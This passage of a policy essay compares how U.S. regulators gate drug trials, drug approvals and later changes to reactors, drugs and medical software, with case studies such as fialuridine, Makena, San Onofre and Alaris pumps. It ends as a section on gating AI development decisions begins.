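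The 9 percent figure does not reflect the full effect of the review, because companies can ask the FDA for advice and fix obvious faults before filing. It also excludes holds on trials that had already begun.

In September, the FDA (2026) began accepting applications for a pilot program meant to do more of the checking earlier. Outside research institutions help companies prepare their filings, and the agency reviews finished parts before the rest arrive. The FDA keeps its 30-day review and its power to impose a hold. The law firm Arnold & Porter asks how the agency should settle disagreements with these institutions, which will work closely with the companies whose drugs they assess.

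### From a few dozen people to a few thousand

Phase 1 usually involves 20 to 80 people, most often healthy volunteers, though cancer drugs generally go straight to patients. Doctors raise the dose in small steps and track how the body absorbs the drug, how long it stays there and what side effects appear. Phase 2 tests the drug in up to several hundred patients to see whether it seems to work and at what dose. Phase 3 compares it with a placebo or an existing treatment in several hundred to several thousand patients. Researchers usually assign the treatments at random, so that differences between the groups are likely to come from the drug.

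The FDA, the ethics board and the company can each stop a trial during any phase. Large trials often also have a data monitoring committee, a group of outside experts who are allowed to see which patients got the drug while the company's researchers are not. The committee advises the company to stop the trial if patients are being harmed, or if the drug already looks clearly useless or better.

A recent cancer trial shows how these powers work together. MacroGenics paused enrollment in a Phase 2 trial of lorigerlimab after serious safety events in four patients, including a death related to the treatment, and told the FDA. According to CancerNetwork's *FDA Issues Partial Clinical Hold on Lorigerlimab Trial in Gynecologic Cancers*, the agency then barred new patients but allowed those already in the trial to continue. After that, the company could not restart enrollment without the FDA's agreement.

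This depends on the regulator learning of harm quickly. Carpenter and Ezell point out that the FDA sees trials and their results on roughly the same schedule as the company, though in less detail. A reviewer who learned about deaths in a trial only from the final application would be too late to protect the patients in it.

Companies usually meet the FDA after Phase 2, before committing to Phase 3, the most expensive trials, to discuss whether it is safe to proceed, which dose to use, and what result would count as success. The meeting is only loosely a gate. The FDA can put a Phase 3 trial on hold if it is unsafe or clearly deficient, but not merely because the agency dislikes the plan. A company can ignore the FDA's advice and risk having its final application rejected. It can also ask for a written agreement on the trial's design, which the FDA may abandon only if an important scientific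 problem emerges later.

This cheap meeting helps with the problem of sunk costs. A company that learns in advance what evidence the regulator wants can drop a weak drug before Phase 3, and the regulator finds it harder to make new demands later.

### A danger that took nine weeks or more to appear

Small early trials protect people well against harms that appear quickly, but they gave much less protection to patients who took fialuridine, an experimental drug for hepatitis B.

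In 1993, doctors at the National Institutes of Health began giving fialuridine to 15 patients in a trial planned to last 24 weeks. Earlier trials had lasted no more than four weeks. In the thirteenth week one patient developed liver failure, and the doctors stopped the trial. Robin McKenzie and colleagues reported in the *New England Journal of Medicine* in 1995 that seven patients had severe liver damage. Five died, and two survived after liver transplants.

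The drug had slowly damaged mitochondria, the parts of cells that supply energy. The standard animal tests had not revealed this. By the time the first patient became obviously ill, it was too late for stopping the drug to help several others. The power to order an immediate halt does little to protect patients when the warning signs appear only after the injury.

Still, only 15 people were taking fialuridine in that trial. If it had gone straight from short safety tests to pharmacies, it could have killed thousands. Testing in phases did not reveal the danger in advance, but it kept the number of victims small. For harms that appear slowly, a cautious regulator should limit both how long people take a drug and how many take it, and should examine the first long-term patients before adding more.

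### Where drugs fail

The standard success rates come from a 2021 study by the industry association BIO and two data firms. The study followed development programs from 2011 to 2020, counting each drug for each disease as a separate program. The table applies the study's rates to 1,000 programs entering Phase 1.

| Stage | Programs entering | Share that moved on | Programs lost |
|---|---:|---:|---:|
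| Phase 1 | 1,000 | 52.0% | 480 |
| Phase 2 | 520 | 28.9% | 370 |
| Phase 3 | 150 | 57.8% | 63 |
| FDA review | 87 | 90.6% | 8 |

About 79 of every 1,000 drug programs win approval. Only 8 of the 921 failures happen during the FDA's final review. Phase 2, the first serious test of whether a drug works, eliminates 71 percent of the programs that reach it.

Companies also abandon drugs that they expect the FDA to refuse, so the 8 late failures do not measure the final veto's effect. Companies would drop some of these drugs even without a regulator, because insurers and doctors want treatments that work. The table does not show which reason applied.

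Comparing a year's filings with its approvals does not give a success rate either. The FDA's drug center approved 46 novel drugs in 2025, according to FDA's *DTS 2025 Annual Report*. But 750 of that year's 1,960 INDs were for research rather than commercial development, and most of the INDs that do lead to new drugs will do so years from now.

Many trials end for reasons unrelated to safety or effectiveness. *Genetic factors associated with reasons for clinical trial stoppage* used a language model to classify 28,561 stopped trials by the explanations their organizers gave. About 37 percent had failed to recruit enough people. Safety or side effects stopped 977 trials (3.4 percent), and negative results, such as a lack of benefit, stopped 2,197 (under 8 percent). Safety stops were relatively more common in Phase 1 and negative results in Phases 2 and 3, which fits the purpose of each phase.

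*Terminated Trials in the ClinicalTrials.gov Results Database* covered only trials that had enrolled patients and published results, and it attributed a larger share of stops to evidence than the previous study did. Of the 905 terminated trials, 68 percent had ended for reasons other than the scientific data they produced. Slow recruitment was again the main cause.

Counts of stopped trials understate scientific failure, because a trial can run to its planned end and show that the drug doesn't work. In a 2016 article in *Nature Reviews Drug Discovery*, Richard Harrison counted failed drugs instead. Of the 174 failures in Phase 2 or later between 2013 and 2015 for which companies gave a reason, 52 percent were due to lack of effectiveness and 24 percent to safety. Most of the rest were business decisions, for example because a rival drug had reached the market first.

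Companies have some reason to attribute a project's end to a change of strategy rather than an embarrassing result, so the reported share of projects stopped for business reasons may be too high. Even so, anyone judging a veto by the number of projects that stop should first exclude those that ran out of money, customers or volunteers.

### The marketing application

A company that completes Phase 3 files a new drug application for permission to sell the drug, or a biologics license application for products such as antibodies and vaccines. It submits the trial results, the animal data, details of the factory and the proposed label. The FDA must decide whether there is substantial evidence that the drug works and whether its benefits outweigh its risks for the intended patients. A severe side effect might be acceptable in a cancer drug but not in a cold remedy.

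The FDA first has 60 days to decide whether the application is complete enough to review. Citeline's *US FDA Inconsistency?* notes that refusals at this stage mostly concern drugs for rare and neurological diseases, although Moderna's flu vaccine received one in 2026. Doctors, chemists, toxicologists and statisticians then examine the evidence. The statisticians often rerun the company's analysis from individual patient records, and inspectors may visit the factory and the trial sites. The agency can consult a panel of outside experts but is not bound by their vote.

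For a drug with a new active ingredient, the FDA aims to finish its review within ten months of the 60-day check, or within six months if the drug could be a major improvement in treating a serious condition. If the FDA misses this goal, the company has to keep waiting for a decision.

A stricter default for marketing applications than for trials seems sensible. If the FDA mistakenly allows a Phase 1 trial to start, a few dozen monitored volunteers are exposed, and the agency can impose a hold the next day. If it mistakenly approves a drug, perhaps a million people take it, many without seeing a doctor again for months.

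For decades the agency usually expected two convincing Phase 3 trials. In a trial with the usual statistical threshold, a useless drug has a 1 in 40 chance of appearing beneficial through luck. The chance of this happening in two independent trials is 1 in 1,600.

The second trial also rejects some good drugs. If 100 drugs enter Phase 3, 40 of them work, and each trial detects a working drug 90 percent of the time, then on average 36 good drugs and 1.5 useless ones pass one trial. If each drug must succeed in two trials, about 32 good drugs and almost no useless ones pass. The second trial therefore removes about 1.5 useless drugs and more than three good ones. This calculation covers only errors due to chance. A second trial at other hospitals can also expose unusual patients, careless measurement or fraud in the first.

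Draft guidance from June 2026 would relax the two-trial convention. Cooley's *HHS and Congress Push to Streamline and Onshore Clinical Trials* (2026) explains that the draft treats several trials as one way to prove effectiveness and widens the circumstances in which one good trial plus supporting evidence could be enough. The supporting evidence might come from knowledge of how the drug works or from a trial in a related disease.

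### Refusals and the letters that explain them

If the FDA will not approve an application as it stands, it sends a complete response letter listing the deficiencies. The company can fix them and reapply, withdraw, or ask for a hearing. The same drug may be refused several times. BioWorld reported in March 2026 that Aldeyra had received its third refusal for reproxalap, an eye drug, because the FDA still found no consistent evidence that it worked.

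Leonard Sacks and colleagues at the FDA studied all 302 applications for new active ingredients that companies first submitted between 2000 and 2012. They reported in *JAMA* in 2014 that the agency approved half, 151, in the first round and another 71 after a median delay of 435 days. The other 80, or 26 percent, were still unapproved at the end of the study. BIO's failure rate for this stage is much lower, but it covers later years and a wider mix of products, including new forms of old drugs.

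Some of the problems began long before the application. Of the 151 drugs refused in the first round, 24 had uncertainties about the right dose, and 20 had trials that measured something other than a clear benefit to patients. The meeting after Phase 2 is held partly to catch such mistakes.

Safety problems were about equally common among drugs that were never approved and those approved later, affecting just over half of each group. Poor evidence of effectiveness was much more common among the never-approved drugs, at 76 percent compared with 39 percent of those approved later. A company can often manage a safety concern with a warning, a lower dose or more data, but none of these will make an ineffective drug work.

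For most of the FDA's history, the public could not read the letters it sent to companies when it declined to approve a drug. In a 2015 *BMJ* study, Peter Lurie and colleagues compared 61 of these letters, from 2008 to 2013, with the companies' press releases. The press releases left out about 85 percent of the FDA's points about safety and effectiveness. In seven letters the FDA noted higher death rates among patients who took the drug, and only one company mentioned this to the public.

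The FDA started publishing its drug rejection letters in bulk in July 2025, with more than 200. That September it released 89 more on pending or withdrawn applications, and FDA officials promised to publish future letters soon after sending them. Applied Clinical Trials' *FDA Pauses Real-Time Release of Drug Rejection Letters* (2026) reports that the agency stopped in April 2026, after an unnamed drug company complained that the letters exposed confidential business information. The agency posted another 14 on July 10, according to Fierce Biotech's *FDA releases 14 new drug rejection letters*. By November the releases appeared to have stopped again (Liu, 2026, *FDA appears to pause controversial speedy review program, complete response letter disclosures*).

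Applied Clinical Trials says the FDA has also proposed a rule that would make it easier to publish the letters. Publication matters when designing a veto because outsiders can't tell whether a secret refusal was justified, or whether the company later solved the problem or just found a more agreeable reviewer.

### What the FDA learns after approval

Even a large set of trials can miss an uncommon side effect. If the true risk is *p* per patient, the chance of seeing no case among *n* patients is (1 − *p*) to the power *n*, which falls to 5 percent when *p* is about 3 divided by *n*. An international guideline that the FDA follows recommends that about 1,500 people take a drug for a long-term condition before it is approved. If none of them suffers liver failure, the true risk could still plausibly be as high as 1 in 500, or 2,000 cases among a million users.

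In a 2017 *JAMA* study, Nicholas Downing and colleagues tracked 222 drugs that the FDA had approved from 2001 to 2010, with a median follow-up of 11.7 years. Safety problems found after approval led to three withdrawals, 61 boxed warnings (prominent warnings on drug labels) and 59 public safety notices, affecting 71 of the drugs, or 32 percent. For those drugs, the first such action came a median of 4.2 years after approval.

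Only three drugs left the market for safety reasons, and a new warning can make a useful drug safer by keeping it away from patients it could harm, so a third of the approvals were not necessarily mistakes. But a regulator that stopped monitoring drugs once it approved them would have missed the problems that led to these withdrawals and warnings.

After approval, companies must keep reporting side effects, and must report serious and unexpected ones within 15 days. The FDA can demand new warnings and further studies, restrict how doctors supply a drug, or seek its withdrawal. Companies also need permission for some changes to an approved drug. However, removing a drug is much harder than refusing to approve it. The FDA generally has to make a case and offer the company a hearing while sales continue, so the company benefits from delay.

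The required studies also often run late. Thomas Moore and Curt Furberg (2014) looked at the drugs that the FDA approved in 2008 and found that about five years later, companies had fulfilled only 26 of 85 study requirements and commitments. A few more studies were awaiting the FDA's review, and some trials were too long to have finished by then. Still, approval weakens the incentives to complete these studies. A company cannot sell a drug until it produces the evidence needed for approval. Once the drug is on the market, a finished study might reduce its sales, and patients who can get the drug from their doctor have little reason to join a trial in which they might get a placebo.

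Since 2007 the FDA has been able to fine companies that miss deadlines for required safety studies. A fine is weaker than a refusal, especially when the drug earns more than the fine.

### Accelerated approval

The FDA sometimes lets a company supply part of the evidence after a drug is on sale. It created this route, called accelerated approval, in 1992, largely in response to AIDS. A drug for a serious illness can qualify if it improves a surrogate endpoint, a measurement such as tumor size that is reasonably likely to predict a real benefit. The company must then run a confirmatory trial to find out whether patients live longer or feel better.

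Approving drugs before survival data were available worked well for HIV. In 1996 the FDA approved indinavir, one of the first drugs in a powerful new class, in 42 days, on evidence that included the amount of virus in patients' blood. Later trials confirmed that such drugs prevented deaths, and American deaths from AIDS fell by nearly half between 1996 and 1997. Many people would have died if the FDA had waited years for survival data.

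A plausible surrogate can also be dangerously wrong. In the 1980s doctors gave heart-attack survivors drugs that suppressed irregular heartbeats, since patients with more irregular beats were more likely to die. Two of these drugs, encainide and flecainide, suppressed the irregular beats but increased deaths. In a later trial, 63 of 755 patients taking them died, compared with 26 of 743 on placebo.

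The FDA still refuses drugs when it finds their surrogate endpoint unconvincing. Citeline reports that the agency turned down Disc Medicine's bitopertin because the company had not shown that the change in its chosen biomarker was associated with clinical benefit. The FDA refused the drug even though it had a voucher for an unusually fast review. According to Liu, the FDA has since shelved the voucher program.

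Accelerated approval goes wrong most visibly when the confirmatory trial fails and the drug stays on sale. The FDA approved Makena, an injection to prevent premature birth, in February 2011 because it seemed to reduce births before 37 weeks. A trial of about 1,700 women, finished years later, found no benefit for them or their babies. The FDA proposed withdrawal in October 2020, but the company contested it. Women were still receiving the injection until the final order in April 2023, 12 years after approval and four years after the trial had failed.

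In December 2022, Congress responded to such delays by letting the FDA require that a confirmatory trial be under way before it grants accelerated approval. Congress also gave the agency a faster procedure for withdrawing approval if the company does not run the trial or the trial fails, and required companies to report on the trial's progress every six months.

Ian Liu, Aaron Kesselheim and Edward Cliff (2024) examined 46 uses of cancer drugs that received accelerated approval from 2013 to 2017, each with more than five years of follow-up. The FDA had converted 63 percent to regular approval, but confirmatory trials had shown longer survival or better quality of life for only 43 percent. Some conversions relied on another surrogate, such as the time before the tumor grew again, instead of the evidence of benefit that the FDA had agreed to wait for.

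Accelerated approval is a reasonable trade-off when patients are dying and have no good alternative. But it needs a trial that has already started, a date for the results and a quick way to end sales, because without these it only lowers the standard of proof.

### The cost of waiting

Critics of the FDA argue that its caution causes deaths that nobody notices. A patient injured by an approved drug can be identified and may hire a lawyer, while someone who dies because a good drug arrived two years late usually never knows that it existed. The critics conclude that officials who fear blame will delay too much.

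The economist Sam Peltzman found in 1973 that the number of new drugs had fallen from about 40 a year before the 1962 amendments to about 16 afterwards. William Wardell, a pharmacologist, showed that many drugs reached Britain years before they reached the United States. He emphasized beta-blockers, some of which prevent deaths after a heart attack, and estimated that one, practolol, could save 10,000 American lives a year.

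But the decline in new drugs had begun before 1962 and also occurred in other countries. After outside experts reviewed the older drugs, which the FDA had approved only for safety, the agency eventually found about 1,050 of some 3,440 ineffective. Losing more drugs like those would have harmed nobody. Wardell was right that beta-blockers could save many lives, but his example, practolol, also shows why a regulator might hesitate. It was later found to cause severe damage to the eyes and abdomen, and its maker withdrew the tablets in the mid-1970s.

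A more precise version of the argument is that the FDA should demand less evidence for deadlier diseases. Leah Isakov, Andrew Lo and Vahid Montazerhodjat (2019) weighed the harm from approving a useless drug against the harm from rejecting a good one, using data on how much illness and death each disease causes. For pancreatic cancer, they concluded that the FDA should accept a false positive rate of about 24 to 28 percent, instead of the usual 2.5 percent. For prostate cancer, which kills more slowly, they thought the FDA should be stricter than it is now and accept a rate under 1.5 percent.

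I find the direction of that result more convincing than the exact figures, which depend on how one prices each kind of error.

 Doctors would also have a harder time choosing among treatments if a quarter of useless drugs could reach the market.

There is better evidence that the FDA can save lives by reviewing the same data faster. Since 1992, companies have paid fees that let the agency hire more reviewers, and in return it has accepted target dates for finishing reviews. Tomas Philipson and colleagues estimated in 2008 that the faster reviews had saved between 140,000 and 310,000 years of life. Even when they attributed to the new system all the harm from drugs approved under it and later withdrawn, they estimated a loss of at most about 56,000 years.

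Fast reviews do not seem to be dangerous in themselves. Compared with other drugs in Downing's study, those that the FDA reviewed in under 200 days had fewer later safety problems, and those that it approved just before a deadline had nearly twice as many. Neither pattern proves much about cause, because easy cases may go faster and difficult ones may run up to the deadline. Still, the patterns suggest that hiring more reviewers is a safer way to speed up reviews than pressing existing reviewers to meet deadlines.

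The old gap with Europe has also reversed. Downing and two colleagues found in 2017 that the FDA took a median of 306 days to review new drugs from 2011 to 2015, while the European regulator took 383 days.

The current dispute is mostly about starting trials. Marty Makary, then the FDA commissioner, claimed that getting from a first request for advice to permission for a trial takes about 380 days in the United States, compared with 220 in China, according to the law firm Cooley. *Operation TrialBlazer*, HHS's plan to speed up trials, says that Australian trials can begin fewer than 70 days after the company submits a final plan. That count starts much later in the process, so the Australian figure is not comparable with the other two.

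The formal 30-day wait is only about 8 percent of the 380 days in the United States. Most of the time goes into preparing the evidence and the filing, which fits Carpenter and Ezell's view that required tests cost more than the decision. Members of both parties in Congress want the FDA to try an Australian-style system, in which a company notifies the regulator of certain early trials and relies mainly on an ethics committee's review. That would save more than the 30 days only if it also reduced the evidence companies have to prepare.

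Some delays are the companies' own fault. *HHS plan to speed drug research won’t remove ‘self-inflicted’ delays*, by Bilodeau (2026), quotes Francisco Beca, chief medical officer of a firm that sells AI tools for clinical trials, as saying that companies often design their trials poorly. Beca has an interest in saying so, but the failure rates in Phase 2 and the dosing problems that Sacks found support the claim.

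The FDA is short of staff. *The FDA has over 1k open jobs* (Bilodeau, 2026) describes an agency still recovering in November from a mass departure the year before. Its leadership keeps changing too. Makary resigned in May, and *HHS names new acting FDA commissioner* (Bascom and Cooper, 2026) reports that Sara Brenner will replace Kyle Diamantas, the acting commissioner, whose resignation took effect on December 4.

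## Handling changes to something already approved

A power reactor can run for 60 years or more, and a successful drug may stay on sale even longer. Over that time pumps wear out, suppliers close and better tests appear. Requiring a new license for every modification would tie up the regulator with minor changes such as replacement valves, and operators would put off repairs. But if companies could make any change without permission, the plant or drug would soon no longer match what the regulator had approved.

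Both systems therefore sort changes into classes that determine how much review each change needs before it takes effect. Reactor operators do most of this sorting themselves, judging each change against general criteria. The drug rules list many kinds of change in advance and assign each kind to a class.

### How a reactor operator screens a change

The reactor rule is 10 CFR 50.59, which eCFR's *Changes, tests, and experiments* sets out in full. The operator starts from the final safety analysis report, which it must keep up to date after the plant opens. If a change doesn't affect how the systems in that report do their jobs, or the analysis showing that they will, it needs no further evaluation under this rule. For any other change, the operator needs a license amendment if the change would:

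- make an accident in the report more than minimally more frequent
- make a malfunction of important safety equipment more than minimally more likely
- make the consequences of such an accident more than minimally worse
- do the same for the consequences of such a malfunction
- create the possibility of a new type of accident
- create the possibility of a malfunction with a new kind of result
- exceed or alter a design limit for a barrier that holds in radioactive material, such as the metal tubes around the fuel
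- depart from a calculation method on which the safety case relies.

If none of these applies, the operator can usually make the change without asking the NRC. The main exception is a change to the technical specifications, the operating limits written into the license, which always needs an amendment.

When a reactor operator makes a change without a license amendment, it must write an evaluation explaining why none was needed. It keeps the records of plant changes until the license ends and sends the NRC a summary at least every 24 months, so the agency may not learn of a change until long after it took effect. Inspectors check a sample of the evaluations.

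The amendment process is much more public. *Review of Lessons Learned from the San Onofre Steam Generator Tube Degradation* (Dapas, Dean and Tracy, 2015) explains that the NRC announces the request, lets members of the public ask for a hearing and publishes the reasons for its decision. When an operator screens a change to decide whether it needs an amendment, it therefore also decides, in effect, whether the public can ask for a hearing.

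The present criteria date from 1999. Read strictly, the older test could require approval for even a tiny increase in the chance of an accident. Operators had applied that test inconsistently, according to the NRC's July 2026 proposal, *Modernizing Reactor Licensing, Safety Oversight, and Siting Practices*.

### The San Onofre steam generators

Southern California Edison used both routes when it replaced the steam generators at its two San Onofre reactors in 2010 and 2011. A steam generator transfers heat from radioactive water inside thousands of thin tubes to clean water outside them. The company concluded that the new generators met none of the eight criteria, so it installed them without an amendment. It did need amendments for some related technical specifications, which covered the peak pressure in the containment building after an accident and how to inspect and repair the tubes. NRC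 inspectors reviewed the company's evaluation in 2009 and raised no issues.

On January 31, 2012, a tube in one of the newer generators leaked. The company estimated that a member of the public received at most 0.00005 millirem of radiation, compared with a yearly limit of 100. But inspections found that more than 100 tubes had worn against adjacent tubes. Because of a design error, the flow of water and steam was harsher than predicted and made the tubes vibrate. The company permanently closed both reactors in June 2013.

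Friends of the Earth, an environmental group, argued that the company had broken the law by not seeking an amendment for the generators. The NRC's inspector general found "no assurance that NRC reached the correct conclusion" in 2009, according to The Hill's *Nuke regulator faulted for California plant oversight*. World Nuclear News' *NRC overlooked San Onofre steam generator problem* reports that a former deputy head of the NRC's regional office told the investigators that the agency would not have approved the design.

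Dapas and colleagues, writing for the NRC's staff, defended both the rule and the company's decision. The operator is supposed to establish that a design is sound before applying the eight criteria, which only determine who must approve the change. Nobody had noticed the design error, so nobody could have considered it when applying the criteria.

That is a fair account of the cause, but it also shows a serious limit of self-screening. An operator that wrongly believes a new part is safe will honestly report that it raises no new danger. An amendment review would have given the NRC's specialists a chance to find the error, though they would have started from the same faulty calculations. A rule could instead require the regulator to review any change that is large or unfamiliar, whatever the operator expects it to do. The staff rejected that idea, saying the threshold does not depend on a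 modification's size or complexity.

The company also made mistakes in its paperwork. It had switched from one computer program to another and treated this as an adjustment to an existing method. Inspectors said it was a different method, so the company should have shown that the NRC had approved the program for this use. They called the violation minor because the switch was unlikely ever to need approval. The inspector general also found at least 14 changed methods that the screening had not mentioned.

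When the company then tried to restart one reactor, the two sides disagreed about what counted as a change. The company proposed running it at no more than 70 percent power for up to 150 days before checking the tubes again. The NRC was handling the restart through an exchange of letters, and in May 2013 a licensing board ruled that this amounted to a license amendment. The company gave up on the restart a few weeks later, and the Commission set the ruling aside as moot.

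In January 2008, Duke Energy applied for an amendment to completely upgrade the protection system at its Oconee plant in South Carolina, replacing analog circuits with computers. The system shuts the reactor down automatically. A single software fault can affect several digital channels at once, which is the sort of new malfunction the criteria are meant to catch. The NRC approved the amendment two years later.

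### Old baselines and small steps

The eight criteria compare a change with the safety report, so they work badly if the report is out of date. At San Onofre, inspectors had found that many changes to the steam generators over 25 years were missing from the report. The plant sent the NRC six updates to the report in ten years, and the agency documented reviews of only two, according to World Nuclear News.

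Other plants had worse trouble in the 1990s. Millstone 1, in Connecticut, had for years moved its entire load of hot fuel into the storage pool when refueling, although its safety analysis assumed it would normally move about a third. All three Millstone reactors were out of service by early 1996, and in 1997 the NRC fined the owner $2.1 million for a long list of violations. The scandal over the fuel transfers helped bring about the 1999 rule. An NRC enforcement list also includes "a number of related violations" of 50.59 at the Saint Lucie plant in Florida in 1996.

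Many small changes can add up, even when an operator judges each one correctly. Guidelines from the Nuclear Energy Institute, an industry group, define a "minimal" increase in an accident's consequences as one that uses up no more than 10 percent of the gap between the calculated radiation dose and the legal limit. The NRC has endorsed these guidelines. The rule counts earlier changes as part of the safety report, so the next change starts from the new, higher dose.

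Suppose the limit is 100 units and the calculated dose is 60. Each change may use up a tenth of the remaining margin, so the first may add 4 units and the second 3.6. After *n* changes of the maximum size, the dose is 100 − 40 × 0.9ⁿ, or about 86 after ten. The plant never crosses the limit, but it has lost almost two-thirds of its safety margin without an amendment. The guidelines reduce this problem by setting a lower ceiling for some accidents. For equipment failures, however, anything up to a doubling of the likelihood counts as minimal, so three changes to the same part could in principle make its failure eight times as likely.

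For the two criteria on how often accidents and malfunctions happen, the July proposal would let operators use a plant-wide risk model to show that a change barely affects the estimated frequency of core damage or of a large early release of radioactive material. The model would have to cover the change fully and have been accepted by the NRC in an earlier application. The plant would also have to keep its safety margins and backup defenses.

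A shared number would make it easier to notice when small changes add up, if somebody keeps a running total. It would not have helped with a design error that nobody had put into the model. The agency has also asked whether the method works for digital systems, where a software fault has no obvious failure rate.

### Four classes of drug changes

For drugs, 21 CFR 314.70 classifies changes by their potential to harm the product's identity, strength, quality, purity or potency in ways that matter for patients. The company must assess the effects of every change, whatever the change's class, before selling the altered drug.

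| Change class | When the company may go ahead | Example |
|---|---|---|
| Prior approval | After the FDA approves the change | A different inactive ingredient |
| 30-day notice | 30 days after the FDA receives the notice, unless it objects | A new bottle that does not affect the drug's quality |
| Immediate change with notice | As soon as the FDA receives the notice | A stronger warning on the label |
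| Annual report | At once, with a description in the next yearly report | Less of an ingredient that only adds color |

The company first decides which class a change belongs to, but it has less freedom than a reactor operator because the regulation and FDA guidance list so many examples. During the 30 days, the FDA can still require prior approval. It can also reject a change that the company made immediately and order it to stop distributing the altered product.

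The immediate class is for changes where waiting for approval would probably do more harm than going ahead. A company that learns of a new danger can warn doctors that week. In *Wyeth v. Levine* (2009), the Supreme Court held that this freedom also makes a company responsible for its warnings. Diana Levine, a musician, had lost part of an arm to gangrene after an injection of an anti-nausea drug. Wyeth argued that it could not have both given the stronger warning that state law required and kept to the label the FDA had approved. The Court answered that the company could have strengthened the warning first and sought approval afterwards.

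The case of Eprex shows why a regulator may want to review even a change to a drug's inactive ingredients before it is made. Johnson & Johnson sold Eprex, an anemia drug, outside the United States. In 1998 the company replaced a stabilizer made from human blood because European regulators feared it could spread disease. Some patients' immune systems then began attacking both the drug and the natural hormone it copies, and these patients almost stopped making red blood cells. In 2004 Charles Bennett and colleagues reported 175 such cases linked to Eprex in the *New England Journal of Medicine*. The exact mechanism is still disputed. Prior approval did not prevent the harm, since European regulators had approved the new formula, but having a known date for the change helped doctors connect it to the illness.

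Drug companies can also get a type of manufacturing change approved in advance. In a comparability protocol, the company describes the change it expects to make, the tests it will run and the results it must get. If the FDA agrees, the company can later make the change with a less demanding form of notice.

### Plans for changing medical software

The FDA has extended this idea to medical software. Most medical devices reach the American market after the company shows they are similar enough to a device already on sale. The company itself then decides whether a modification could significantly affect safety or effectiveness. If it thinks not, it records its reasons and ships the new version, much as a reactor operator does under 50.59.

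Requiring a new application for each significant change works poorly for software that learns from data, because each retraining can change its performance. In December 2022 Congress gave the FDA clear authority to approve a predetermined change control plan, which lists changes the company may later make without a new application. The FDA issued final guidance on such plans for AI-enabled software in December 2024 and reissued it in August 2025.

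The first is a description of the planned changes. A company whose software detects strokes on brain scans might plan to retrain it so that it also works with another maker's scanner. "Improve the algorithm" would be too vague, since the reviewer could not tell what to test.

The second part describes how the company will make and test the changes. The company says where it will get new scans, how it will keep the test scans separate from the training scans, and what result the new version must achieve. It might promise to release the update only if the software still finds at least 90 percent of strokes and does no worse for older patients. This part also covers how the company will deliver the update and tell users about it.

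In the last part, the company has to assess the benefits and risks of the changes, both separately and together. Each change might be safe alone, but a more sensitive program combined with a new scanner could produce so many false alarms that doctors start ignoring them.

Caption Guidance, which the FDA cleared for sale in February 2020, is an early example of a product authorized with a plan for later modifications. The software tells a nurse or doctor how to move an ultrasound probe to get a usable picture of the heart. The FDA singled it out in its 2021 action plan for medical AI, partly because of the modification plan. Congress wrote such plans into law almost three years after the software was cleared.

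Changes made under a plan must generally keep the device within its intended use, and a company that departs from the plan may need a new application. A 2019 FDA discussion paper gives the example of intensive-care software that sounds an alarm when a patient becomes unstable. Retraining it to give fewer false alarms could fit within a plan, but claiming that it can predict instability 15 minutes ahead would not, because doctors would use that information differently and the company would need different evidence.

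A plan also can't cover a change that nobody anticipated, or one that the company can't describe well enough to test. Such plans therefore suit routine improvements but are a poor fit for surprising new abilities. If an update fails its agreed test, the company may not release it under the plan.

When a company wants to show that its new device is similar to one with a plan, Congress also requires it to compare the new device with the version the FDA reviewed, not a version changed since then under the plan. Otherwise, devices could drift from what the FDA reviewed, as each new one could start from the last one's unreviewed changes.

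### Certifying the company instead of the product

In 2017 the FDA began a bolder pilot program called Software Precertification, or Pre-Cert. The agency would judge whether a company was good at making safe software, let those that passed release some products with a shorter review or none, and monitor how the products performed in use. Nine companies took part, including Apple, Fitbit, Samsung and Roche.

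The FDA proposed to judge companies on patient safety, product quality, clinical responsibility, cybersecurity and whether their culture was proactive. In 2018 Senators Elizabeth Warren, Patty Murray and Tina Smith asked how the agency would measure these qualities and what legal authority it had for the program. In 2019 the FDA started testing the approach alongside its ordinary reviews to see whether the results were similar.

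Its final report, in September 2022, concluded that the approach would need a new law. Existing law required the FDA to review devices and gave it no general power to excuse a product because its maker had a good record. The agency could not make companies provide more information than the law already required, and it could test the idea on only a few devices. When it authorized a new type of device, it also could not reserve the lighter rules for companies that had passed the appraisal.

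The pilot therefore never showed whether certified companies make safer products. A strong record is useful evidence, but a careful company can still release a bad update, and its standards may slip after a takeover or layoffs. If Congress allowed such a system, the regulator would need a quick way to withdraw a company's certificate and a steady supply of data on the products in use.

In July the NRC proposed a narrower version for reactor calculations, citing the FDA's 2023 guidance on computer models as a precedent. At present an operator often needs an amendment to use a better calculation method. Under the proposal, the NRC would approve an operator's program for checking methods, and the operator could then change the methods it covers without asking each time. The agency would still have to approve a tailored process for each method, because a good check for a water-flow model may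 be useless for a model of metal fatigue. This is safer than certifying a whole company because the permission covers a defined task with its own tests.

In August, the NRC expected to publish the final rule in December 2026. According to Patel, its chairman had earlier told reporters that the Commission might not review the rule until early 2027.

### What recalls show about software changes

The best evidence that software updates need care is an old FDA analysis of 3,140 medical device recalls from 1992 to 1998. The FDA attributed 242 of them to software. In 192 of those, or 79 percent, the company had introduced the fault when it changed the software after the product first went on sale. A regulator who looked only at first releases would therefore have missed the source of most of these software recalls. This doesn't show that a typical update is more dangerous than a first release,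 because companies may release many updates for each original version.

Software has since become a larger part of the problem. Homa Alemzadeh and colleagues (2013) examined 5,294 recalls from 2006 to 2011 and attributed almost 23 percent to computer-related failures, which include some hardware failures as well as software ones. Branden Lee and colleagues reported in *JAMA Health Forum* in 2025 that 60 of 950 AI devices had been recalled, in 182 separate events. About 43 percent of the recalls came within a year of authorization. The study does not show how many of the faults came from updates.

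Changes can pile up when a company screens them itself. Over the years, Becton Dickinson modified its Alaris pumps, which hospitals use to drip drugs into patients' veins, without getting a new clearance for all the changes. In February 2020 it recalled about 774,000 units over software errors and other faults, after reports of 55 injuries and one death, and halted most new sales. It then had to submit the changes together, and the FDA did not clear the updated system until July 2023. Reviewing the changes as they came would probably have been much easier.

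Changes can add up even when the regulator approves every one. Benjamin Rome, Daniel Kramer and Aaron Kesselheim found in a 2014 *JAMA* study that since 1979 the FDA had approved 77 original applications for pacemakers and other heart implants, and 5,829 supplements for changes to them. Half of the original devices had at least 50 supplements.

A 2004 supplement covered the Sprint Fidelis, a thinner version of the wire that connects a defibrillator to the heart, and the FDA approved it without a new trial in patients. Doctors had implanted about 268,000 of the wires worldwide by October 2007, when Medtronic stopped selling them because they were prone to breaking. A broken wire could give the patient unnecessary, painful shocks or fail to deliver a needed one, and surgery to remove it also carried risks.

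## Choosing which AI development decisions to gate

In AI development, much of the best evidence arrives only after some decisions have become hard to undo. The table lists seven decisions that a law or board rule could gate, in the order a project usually reaches them. Some of the parallels with reactor and drug licensing are loose.

| Decision | What becomes hard to reverse | Evidence by then | What refusal costs | Could an outsider see a skipped gate? | Closest stage |
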